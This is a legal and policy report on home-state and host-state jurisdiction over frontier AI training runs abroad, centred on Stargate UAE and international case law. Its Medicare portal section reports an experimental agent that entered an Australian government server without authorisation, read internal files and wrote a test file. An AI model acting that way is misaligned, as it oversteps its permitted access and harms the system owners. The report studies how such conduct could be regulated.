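# Home-State and Host-State Responsibility for AI Training Runs on Foreign Compute

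## What is a training run on foreign compute, and who takes part in it?

A training run is the continuous computation in which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns, usually over weeks or months on one or more clusters of specialised chips. "Compute" is the industry's word for computing capacity, and a company trains on foreign compute when it carries out a run in a data center outside the country where it is based. Several governments can then claim authority over the same run: those of the developer's country, the country where the machines are located, the country where the company running the machines is based, and the country whose export law governs the chips. This overlap matters most for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, because they might acquire dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons, while still in training.

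At the start of a run, the model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, with random values. The developer's software feeds in a batch of text or other data, measures the error in the model's predictions, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce that error. It then repeats the process with the next batch. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it requires. A current data-center chip can sustain roughly 10^15 operations a second in training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take one chip about 3,000 years, or 50,000 chips a little over three weeks.

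Each of those chips handles part of the data or part of the model, and the chips must exchange results at every step before any of them can continue, so a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. Developers therefore put the chips in one building or a few neighbouring ones. They can also link distant sites by fast optical fibre, though this usually slows training, and a run spread across a border in this way would have two host countries. During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which training can resume, on the same machines or on others.

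### The parties and the states behind them

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, a survey by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of where the large cloud companies keep their AI chips, divides the supply of compute into four links. Some companies design and market the chips, others manufacture them, others install them and sell access to them, and a last group uses them to develop or run AI systems. Any two of these links can be in different countries.

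The developer designs the model and decides how to train it. Its home state is the country where it is headquartered or legally registered, and these may be different countries. The host state is the country where the data center is located. A cloud provider often runs the cluster and supplies its capacity to the developer. The country where the provider is headquartered is the provider state. The provider may own neither the chips nor the building, which can belong to a local construction or property company. The chip supplier usually has no part in the run, but US export rules still apply to advanced chips after shipment, which makes the United States the main chip-controlling state at present.

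One company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, trains its own models in its own data centers on chips it designed. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that the owner of a private cluster may use it for its own models or rent it to someone else. Knowing who owns a cluster therefore doesn't reliably show who is training models on it.

### Stargate UAE

The largest of the Gulf projects involves companies from three countries. Stargate UAE is a planned 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus that the presidents of the UAE and the United States unveiled in May 2025 under a government-to-government technology framework, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). According to the partners' joint announcement, SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the Emirati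 company G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco provides security and networking. The New Arab describes G42 as state-backed. Khazna Data Centres, which belongs to G42, develops the site.

| Part in the project | Company | Country | Position of that country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and joint operator | OpenAI | United States | Home state |
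| Joint operator, supplying the cloud | Oracle | United States | Provider state |
| Builder of the data center | G42, through Khazna | United Arab Emirates | Host state |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia | United States | Chip-controlling state |
| Network and security supplier | Cisco | United States | No separate position |
| Partner in the wider Stargate venture | SoftBank | Japan | None of the four |

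The United States therefore holds three of the four positions and the Emirates hold one. If the capacity were rented from Core42, G42's own compute company, the Emirates would be both host state and provider state. Core42 is also expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts, EnterpriseAM reports. At that site, the Emirates are the provider state and the United States is the host state.

The site's ownership also ties it to the host government. G42, the builder, is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. His position could make an Emirati order concerning the site easier to carry out, or make the government less likely to issue one if it would cost G42 money.

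The site had no publicly confirmed operating capacity in late October 2026. The partners had promised a first 200 megawatts in 2026. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi investment company Mubadala, said this would come in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National (2025). In September 2026 Reuters still described the 200 megawatts as due that year. An undated El Colombiano report, *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, called this phase almost finished. By 27 October the third quarter had ended, and Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, still described the capacity as expected before the end of the year, with its progress unclear. G42 gave a three-year timeline for the full gigawatt in October 2025, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025).

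The remaining four gigawatts are still only planned, and the plans are reportedly changing. Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026, and Iran's armed forces later released a video that marked Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people told Reuters that the Emirati authorities were revising the plan. The first phase would continue with added protection, while the rest would probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Such a network would be harder to inspect than a single campus.

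### Why developers look abroad

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) is the fullest statement of the reasons for building them abroad. The Washington research institute published this scoping paper in August as the start of a nine-month project. The first reason is electricity, since a large AI data center can need gigawatts of reliable power, and in parts of the United States a grid connection takes years. Permits, environmental reviews, and shortages of components and skilled construction workers add delay. Local politics has also become a constraint. Some counties have moratoriums on new data centers, bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing in several states, and some governors want to tax the energy that data centers use.

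Other governments offer abundant energy, quick permits and subsidies. The Gulf states also invest through their sovereign funds, which have taken stakes in AI infrastructure and developers. EnterpriseAM reports that MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. At Stargate UAE, G42 pays for the buildings and the Emirates invest in American sites in return, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Reuters reports that, in exchange for the chips, the Emirates also promised Washington to cut AI ties with China.

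Brookings leaves open how strong the push abroad is, with good reason. The United States has one of the fastest times to power in the world, despite the queues in some regions, and developers there are bypassing the grid by putting power plants next to their data centers. Zanon contrasts the American grid queue with the Emirates' speed of building, but Stargate UAE seems to have missed its third-quarter date. The war has also made the Gulf option riskier. In September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its damaged UAE zones, and a developer that kept its only checkpoints at such a site could lose months of work.

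Construction has continued despite all this. The Middle East had roughly 1 gigawatt of data-center capacity in late 2026, with another 2.2 gigawatts under construction and 12 in planning, according to figures from the property firm JLL that EnterpriseAM cites. These totals include all data centers, most of which will never train a frontier model.

### What the foreign sites are for

Inference means running a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. It needs the same kinds of chips as training, but operators prefer to put them near users, who are waiting for a response. No user is waiting during a training run, so Brookings regards training as far less tied to location. A developer could train a model in whatever country has spare power and then serve it from many others.

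The partners in Stargate UAE describe using it for inference. In their announcement, they promise "low latency inferencing", and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, spoke of connecting the data of every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes nationwide access to ChatGPT and a site able to serve users within a 2,000-mile radius, up to half the world's population. Neither text mentions training. OpenAI calls Stargate its long-term vision for "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world", which could include training but does not commit the company to it.

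The stated purpose is not binding, and the hardware could also be used for training. The partners chose Nvidia's GB300 systems, which belong to the Blackwell generation, and EnterpriseAM reports that no rival chip yet matches Blackwell for training. If each chip draws about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 chips. At roughly 10^15 operations per second each, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about twelve days if the operators had wired them as a single cluster. This rough estimate suggests that even the first phase could support frontier training.

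Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, now a regular part of training, a model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer's software adjusts the weights according to which attempts succeeded. Producing the attempts is inference. A foreign site could produce them and send the results home, and its operator could truthfully call it an inference site. Brookings likewise counts inference for research among the sensitive work that an overseas facility might do. The International Energy Agency forecasts that energy use will shift decisively from training to inference, while the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI trends, judged the direction unclear.

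The census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues provides a dated baseline for Europe. In October 2023, they listed every region where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered AI chips. Only the United States and the Netherlands had Nvidia's H100, then the best chip for training. In Europe, the previous flagship, the A100, was available in the Netherlands, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Sweden and Britain. The UAE had three cloud regions but none of the chips in the survey. The census excluded private clusters and Google's own chips, and it did not count the chips in each region, so it shows where training was possible but not where it took place. Newer European plans include Stargate Norway, which OpenAI announced in July 2025 with the British cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker, for an initial 230 megawatts near Narvik. Norway is the host state, and Britain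 is the provider state for Nscale's part. The announcement does not establish who uses the capacity now, or for what.

None of these statements documents a frontier-scale training run by a US developer in the Gulf or in Europe. This is weak evidence that no such run has happened, because developers seldom publish where they train. Chinese developers may be further along. Press reports in 2025 described some of them training models in South-East Asian data centers, though the companies did not give the details themselves. The companies, construction sites and chip rules already exist, but an American frontier run at Stargate UAE is still a possibility for governments to prepare for.

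### Capability triggers and compute thresholds

A capability trigger is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which training must stop or meet new conditions. For example, the trigger might be that the model can guide a person without scientific training through making a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic have published levels of this general kind in their safety policies, which are company rules and not law. A trigger is attractive because it concerns the danger itself, but it is hard to measure whether a model has reached it. Testers have to give a checkpoint questions and tasks, then judge whether a poor result reflects a real lack of ability or a flawed test. They also work at intervals, so a model can pass the level between tests.

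A compute threshold is an amount of computation, in FLOP or in chip capacity, above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's frontier-model law of 2025 applies above 10^26. A developer can estimate the total before training starts. For a standard language model, it is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. Each weight requires about two operations per token to make a prediction and four to learn from the error. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and below California's. This total doesn't directly measure danger. Better methods get more ability out of the same computation, so a threshold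 that caught every dangerous model in one year may miss some a few years later.

### Four tasks

"Responsibility" for a run covers four different jobs, and a government equipped for one of them may be helpless at another.

Someone has to know that a training run exists, and some parties can tell more easily than others. A host government can see a building and its electricity demand, but a steady load of 200 megawatts looks much the same whether the chips are training a model or answering queries. The operator is better placed, because whoever controls a data center can in theory see what runs inside it, as Jesse Marks of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory told EnterpriseAM. Encryption and contract terms can greatly limit what the operator sees. The developer knows from the start, and if a law requires it to report the run, its home state knows too, without having to inspect anything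 abroad.

Assessing the model requires access to a checkpoint, suitable tests, and people who can interpret the results. Possessing the data center provides none of these, so a state could host the largest cluster in the world and still depend on the developer or another government's laboratory to learn what the model can do.

The trigger determination is an authority's formal finding that a model has or has not reached a capability trigger, and it has legal consequences for the developer. Test results alone don't settle it, because the authority also has to judge how much uncertainty to accept, whose tests to believe, and whether a borderline score counts. Two governments could therefore reach opposite findings from the same test results.

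Stopping the run requires a halt order (a binding instruction to stop) and someone able to carry it out. The developer can end the computation with a command, the cloud provider can close the account, and the host state can, as a last resort, have the power cut. But a developer with a checkpoint in another country can resume training there, so switching off one site may interrupt training only for as long as it takes to find and prepare another cluster.

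## What does international law say about which country may regulate a run, and which must?

International law limits which governments may order a developer to report a training run, submit a checkpoint for testing or stop the computation. Such orders are rules, and a state's right to make rules for given persons or conduct is called prescriptive jurisdiction. Enforcement jurisdiction is its right to carry out those rules by force or seizure, for example by searching a building. A state can have the right to forbid a run without having the right to go and switch it off. No treaty deals specifically with training runs, so the answers come from general rules that courts and lawyers developed for ships, companies, rivers and smuggling.

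### The grounds for making rules

The usual starting point is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. In August 1926, the French steamer Lotus hit a Turkish coal ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish people died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested and convicted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that Turkey could prosecute a foreigner for an act on a foreign ship only if a rule of international law allowed it, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it.

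The court agreed with Turkey. It held that states have wide discretion to apply their laws to people, property and acts abroad, except where a specific rule prohibits this. The officer's negligence had begun on one ship and taken effect on the other, so each country could prosecute the whole incident. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case. Judge Loder, dissenting, thought a country's criminal law could not apply to what a foreigner did in foreign territory. Later treaties reversed the result for collisions at sea, so that only the ship's flag state or the officer's own country may prosecute. Lawyers today read the court's general statement more narrowly and expect a state to show a genuine connection with whatever it regulates.

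The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the accepted connections that allow a state to regulate in its Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States (2018). The Restatement isn't legislation, and an Emirati court need not follow it, but American courts often rely on such restatements. Under its rules on territory and effects, a state may regulate persons, property and conduct within its territory, and conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect there. These rules are reprinted in H2O's *Chua Han Mow v. United States*, a page of an online law casebook.

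If OpenAI trained a model at Stargate UAE, the Emirates would clearly have territorial grounds to regulate the run, because the chips, the building and the local staff are in Abu Dhabi. The United States might also have territorial grounds, because OpenAI's engineers could launch and supervise the run from San Francisco. Under the older *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a country has territorial grounds to regulate conduct that takes place "wholly or in substantial part" within its borders. Directing a run from California for weeks could meet that test, though no court appears to have ruled on such a case.

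Nationality gives the United States a simpler claim. A state may regulate the conduct of its nationals outside its territory, under the Restatement section in H2O's *United States v. Walczak* (1986). Congress could therefore set conditions on OpenAI's training wherever it took place, and on the cloud services Oracle supplies for it. Congress could also regulate individual Americans who work at the site for another company. The Emirates have the equivalent claim over G42 and Core42, including at Core42's cluster in New York.

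Many more countries can use the effects ground, but it is harder to use in time to prevent harm. It suits a case like Chua's, in which a man in Malaysia arranged shipments of heroin to the United States. A model still in training may have had no effect outside the data center. The Restatement (Third) also covered conduct *intended* to have a substantial effect, though the newer rule omits that wording. But a developer doesn't normally intend a disaster, and neither version mentions risk. A country that fears a model in training therefore has a weak claim until harm has happened or is very near. It can still regulate the finished model when the developer offers it for sale there, because the sale takes place on its territory. This is how the EU's AI Act reaches models trained elsewhere.

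The protective principle looks better suited to dangerous capabilities, because it concerns threats to the state. The Restatement's section, quoted in H2O's *United States v. Campbell*, allows a state to regulate certain conduct by foreigners abroad "directed against the security of the state" or against a few other fundamental interests. Its examples include espionage, counterfeiting the state's currency and murdering its officials. A commercial training run isn't directed against anyone. If a developer trained a model for an attack on a particular country, that country could invoke the principle, but invoking it on the general claim that powerful models threaten every state would go far beyond these examples.

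| Ground | Connection needed | Likely claimant for an OpenAI run in Abu Dhabi | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Persons, property or conduct within the state | United Arab Emirates, and possibly the United States | How much direction from California is enough |
| Nationality | The person or company is the state's national | United States | A subsidiary registered in Abu Dhabi is Emirati |
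| Effects | A substantial effect within the state | Any country that the model harms | Little to point to before harm occurs |
| Protection of the state | A foreigner's conduct abroad, directed against the state's security | Probably none | A commercial run has no such target |

None of these grounds depends on where a machine was made, so the American claim to control chips after export is more open to dispute. That claim relies partly on conditions that buyers accept.

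### No general order of priority

Several states can thus regulate the same run at once. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* offered a way to choose between them by subjecting every ground for jurisdiction to a test of reasonableness. An American court applying that test weighed each country's links to the conduct and its interest in regulating it, and a state was expected to give way if the other's interest was clearly greater. The *Restatement (Fourth)* concluded that states do not treat such weighing as a duty under international law, but it kept reasonableness as a guide for American courts interpreting American statutes. Some international lawyers disagree and still regard reasonableness as a limit that binds states.

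Neither view gives the host state or the home state priority in every case. Often this causes no direct conflict. If American law required OpenAI to stop at a capability trigger and Emirati law allowed it to continue, the company could obey both by stopping. The stricter rule would prevail in practice, whichever country had made it. A choice between the two countries' rules is necessary only when the company cannot obey both, such as when one orders it to stop and the other orders it to keep a contracted service running. National courts have faced such conflicts in other industries.

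### The Medicare portal

An incident in June 2026 shows how the effects ground works when harm has already occurred. OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model about per-person government spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The model was working as an agent, meaning it could take a series of actions on the internet without a person approving each one.

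Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. The agent then read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. In its first notice, OpenAI said its review had found no sign of access to credentials. Anews reports that the company later listed credentials among what the model had reached. OpenAI has maintained throughout that it found no evidence of access to individual patient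 records.

The agent was not in public use at the time. Information Age describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It is less clear whether the company was training or testing it. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says its models gained unauthorised access to Australian government sites "during internal training and evaluation", but that phrase covers incidents at more than one agency. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* spoke of "an internal evaluation". BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* calls the episode a training exercise but also refers to an evaluation. Testing is more likely, since the company's spokesperson used the more specific term. The difference may have been small, because a developer can use the same kind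 of task to train a model or to test it.

These accounts do not establish where the computers were, so the incident can't serve as an example of training on foreign compute. The location makes no difference to the effects ground, however. Under the reasoning of the Permanent Court of International Justice, a country may treat an offence as committed on its territory if its effects occurred there. The agent got into an Australian government system and read files that were not public, so Australia could legislate for such conduct wherever the chips were. Someone might object that the effect was not "substantial", since the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later described the hack as minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, although it led to a forensic investigation and a government review.

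A state's right to regulate has little effect until the state makes rules. In September Australian ministers publicly asked whether OpenAI had broken the law, and ITPro noted that Australia already prohibits computer intrusions. By November, however, HeadTopics reported that the agent had broken no current law. The federal police had not opened an investigation, but that was because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. It plans mandatory safety standards, a regulator able to test models independently, and deadlines for reporting incidents, and it is considering a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Legislation is due in 2027, according to Information Age.

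Australia also learned of the intrusion late. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The team did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, until 10 September, 83 days after the event. The message went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff first read it the following afternoon. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese complained about the delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. A country whose only link to a run is the harm it suffers must either detect that harm itself or rely on others to tell it what happened.

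### Carrying out a rule abroad

In the Lotus case, the Permanent Court of International Justice gave states wide freedom to make rules about events abroad but almost none to enforce them there. A state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a treaty or customary rule permits it. The court said that a warship's captain who came upon a collision between a ship of his own country and a foreign one would break international law if he sent an officer aboard the foreign ship to investigate or take evidence. Turkey could prosecute the officer of the Lotus because he had come ashore in Turkey.

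A US halt order to OpenAI would work the same way. The government could fine the company, prosecute its managers or seize its assets in the United States, and that threat would give OpenAI a strong reason to end the run. It could do so with a command from San Francisco, without any American official acting in Abu Dhabi. But if the US government sent officers to the data center to copy a checkpoint or disconnect the chips without Emirati consent, it would violate Emirati sovereignty. This would be true even if an American company had rented the whole site, because a lease does not turn Emirati land into American territory.

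A state needs consent to carry out an inspection on another state's territory, even when it has good reasons for one. In October 1946, mines in Albanian waters badly damaged two British destroyers. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes, partly to recover mines as evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice found Albania responsible for the explosions but still ruled that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty. By the same logic, a home state with a well-founded suspicion that a model had passed a capability trigger would not be entitled to inspect the host's data center without the host's consent.

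The law on remote access is less settled. An American official could log in to the Abu Dhabi cluster from Washington, and governments disagree about whether this counts as an exercise of power in the United Arab Emirates. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime allows one party to access data stored in another if the person with lawful authority over the data agrees, but it binds only the states that have joined it. For testing, OpenAI could avoid the problem by copying the checkpoint to California and giving officials access there. This requires a cooperative developer, a fast enough connection and the right to move the weights, and it does not help officials confirm that the copy matches the model on the cluster.

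The same limits apply to the Emirates. Their police can enter the building and their officials can have the power cut, but they can't compel an engineer in San Francisco to hand over a password or delete a checkpoint stored there. The host state has to ask the home state to put pressure on the people who control the model, and the home state has to ask the host to stop the machines.

### When a company changes nationality

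The American claim to regulate OpenAI's run through nationality depends on which company is doing the training, because a corporate group may include dozens of companies registered in different countries. The leading case on corporate nationality is *Barcelona Traction* (1970), also from the International Court of Justice. The company was registered in Canada and supplied electricity in Spain, and most of its shareholders, according to Belgium, were Belgian. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt, Belgium brought a claim against Spain on the shareholders' behalf. The International Court rejected the claim, holding that the right to protect a company belongs to the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office, which was Canada.

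By this test, a subsidiary that OpenAI registered in Abu Dhabi would be an Emirati company, even if the American parent owned every share. The Emirates would then have both the territorial and the nationality claim over the run. A branch office, by contrast, is legally part of the parent and keeps the parent's nationality. A developer could choose between the two for tax reasons, for convenience, or to escape a rule at home.

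*Barcelona Traction* concerned a state's right to bring a claim for an injury to one of its nationals (diplomatic protection), not its right to make rules. Lawyers often use the same test for both, but states have sometimes gone further when they legislate. US sanctions on Iran, for example, bind foreign companies that Americans own or control. Other countries may object to such laws, and a company subject to conflicting rules can face penalties in both countries. Congress could reduce this conflict by applying a training rule to the American parent and requiring it to keep its subsidiaries within the same limits. The US would then enforce the rule against a US company on US territory. It could also still claim territorial jurisdiction based on the work in California after the contracting company changed, as long as the engineers stayed there.

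The test can also give a company a different nationality from the country where its managers work. Alibaba's parent company has its headquarters in the Chinese city of Hangzhou but is registered in the Cayman Islands, so under the rule in *Barcelona Traction* it has Cayman nationality. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, proposed an exception in its 2006 articles on diplomatic protection. If foreigners control a company, it has no substantial business where it is registered, and its management and financial control are both in one other country, it takes the nationality of that other country. A mailbox subsidiary in a tax haven, run from San Francisco, could therefore count as American. A subsidiary registered in Abu Dhabi that trained a model there probably could not, because the training would itself be substantial business.

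### The duty to take care

Everything so far concerns what a state may do. A state is not automatically responsible for what a private company does on its territory, but it must take reasonable care that the company's acts do not injure other states. This duty is called due diligence, and its main source is again *Corfu Channel*. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it concluded that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, and Albania had warned no one. It held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states.

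The word "knowingly" matters for a host state because a government that sees only a data center's electricity bill doesn't know that a model inside can help people make biological weapons. The court accepted that control of territory alone does not prove knowledge, but judges may infer knowledge from circumstantial evidence, since the injured state can't investigate there itself. If the developer or its home government had told the Emirates that a model had passed a trigger, the Emirates could no longer plead ignorance. An injured state would still have to show that letting the run continue had violated its rights, and a model's dangerous ability may not violate any state's rights if the model has never left the server.

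In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice made this duty more specific. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina, and a treaty required each country to inform the other about such projects. The court held that due diligence requires a government to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and supervise private operators. Where an industrial project may do significant harm across a border, the state must have its environmental impact assessed before work begins, and the operator must monitor the effects for as long as the plant runs. A host state that applied this standard to a cluster would arrange tests both before and during training. However, the court based its reasoning on environmental law, and no court has applied it to AI models.

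The outcome also shows the limits of such duties. The judges found that Uruguay had violated its procedural duties by failing to notify Argentina properly, but they found no proof that the mill then in operation had polluted the river in breach of the treaty. They declined to order the mill's closure, and it continued to run.

### Do the 2001 articles fit a training run?

The International Law Commission's articles on the Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities (2001) set out these duties in the most detail. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, though parts of them reflect customary law that binds all states. The main duties fall on the "state of origin", which must decide in advance whether to authorise a hazardous activity, based on an assessment of the risk of harm abroad. If the risk is significant, it must notify the states likely to be affected, give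 them the technical information, and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding. If an operator breaks the conditions of its authorisation, the state must take suitable action, which can include ending the authorisation.

The articles' definition of risk suits frontier AI well. It covers a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many people who worry about these models describe the danger. The articles also let a state withhold national-security information and industrial secrets, which addresses two likely objections to sharing test results.

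The main obstacle is that the articles cover only harm through the "physical consequences" of an activity, so they fit a data center's pollution much better than the model inside. In an example from the Commission's commentary, an accidental explosion at a weapons depot would be a physical consequence of storing weapons, but somebody's later decision to use the weapons in a war would not. The danger of a model that could help a terrorist also depends on what another person does with it, so the articles probably don't apply. An agent that escaped from a training run and damaged a foreign power station would come closer to being covered, because the damage would not depend on a further human decision. Reading files on the Medicare portal caused no physical harm, so it would fall outside the articles.

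The procedure would also be hard to follow. Argentina was the obvious country for Uruguay to notify, but a dangerous model could harm people anywhere, and the host can't easily tell which states are "likely to be affected". A six-month wait would be several times longer than a run of a few weeks. Host governments could partly solve this by assessing and notifying when they license a large cluster, well before any run begins, but they would learn little about the abilities of a model that hadn't been trained yet.

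Even if the articles did apply, they might give the same duties to two countries. The state of origin is the one in whose territory, or otherwise under whose "jurisdiction or control", people plan or carry out the activity. OpenAI could plan a run in San Francisco and carry it out in Abu Dhabi. The Commission's commentary gives the territorial state's jurisdiction precedence when claims compete, which points to the Emirates. Under the same commentary, states with concurrent jurisdiction should comply individually and, where appropriate, together, so the United States could not leave the matter entirely to the Emirates. The host would have the clearer duty, although the developer's home state may find it much easier to obtain and understand the test results.

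Governments have discussed a duty that does not depend on physical harm. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts carried out with information technology. France and the Netherlands regard due diligence in cyberspace as binding law, while Britain said in 2021 that states' practice did not yet support a binding rule. Governments therefore disagree about whether a host state has a legal duty to prevent a harmful cyberattack from a data center on its territory.

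The home state's duty is weaker still when its companies act abroad. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) note that human rights law does not generally require states to regulate their companies' activities in other countries, or prohibit them from doing so. Some UN human rights bodies have since argued for a firmer duty. States can also create one by treaty, as they did for seabed mining, where a country that sponsors a mining company takes on duties itself. No treaty imposes such duties on the home state of an AI developer.

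## What can the developer's home country do?

The United States can make rules for OpenAI's training runs in Abu Dhabi because OpenAI is an American company, but by the end of 2026 it had made few. Federal agencies could test a model if the developer agreed, and three states had passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. No American authority had a power specifically for halting a training run. In practice, the government has more power over an American developer than these laws alone provide, because the staff, the software and usually the controls of a run are within its reach.

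### Finding out about a run

No federal law in force requires developers to report training runs as such, at home or abroad. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports for runs above 10^26 operations, under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make the reports quarterly. The proposed rule covered American citizens, companies organised under American law and those companies' foreign branches. An OpenAI run in Abu Dhabi would have counted, but a run by a separately registered Emirati subsidiary might not have. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the department never finished the rule. A later president could restore the requirement without new legislation as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

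State laws fill part of the gap. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). This definition attaches the duties to the developer and doesn't mention where the training happens, so OpenAI would have the same duties for a run in Abu Dhabi as for one in Texas. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

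Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same template, but the two also refer to activity within the state. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models that a company developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final law, does not mention location where it requires developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents. A separate clause forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State" unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* treats such a link to Illinois as a condition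 for the whole Act. A company that trained a model in Abu Dhabi and sold it in Chicago would meet that condition through the sale.

California's power over foreign training runs is also limited. American courts generally presume that a state's statutes don't govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended them to, so a developer could argue that a foreign run has too little connection to California. OpenAI would struggle to make that argument because it directs its work from San Francisco.

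Under these laws, governments would often learn of a dangerous model too late. Illinois and New York require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and California within 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But under the Illinois law, a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon is not itself an incident. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals the model's weights. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have qualified, because it fell far below the law's threshold for catastrophe of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

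Large developers must also send the Illinois emergency agency a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. A three-week run could begin and end between two summaries. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) describes a similar duty to inform California's Office of Emergency Services. Neither duty requires developers to give advance notice of a run or its location.

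### Testing the model

The US federal government is better equipped to assess a model than to discover one. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order directing officials to set up voluntary tests. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, has a central role in these tests. The order calls for a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may ask about a model still in development. They may also give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct engagement with testing before deployment.

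The order has no provision on where a model is trained, so OpenAI could submit a checkpoint from Abu Dhabi on the same terms as one from Texas. Distance is a small obstacle. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry to California in about 27 minutes.

American officials would still need the developer's agreement, and the order's timetable is tied to release rather than training. A run may have been over for weeks when the 30 days begin, and an internal model, like the one that entered the Medicare portal, might never reach that stage. The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so a model could cross a biological capability trigger without changing the NSA's result.

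The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, goes further on timing. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities "during training and deployment" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). They also promised an internal oversight team, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The wording has no geographical limit, so the promise covers a signatory's training runs in the Gulf.

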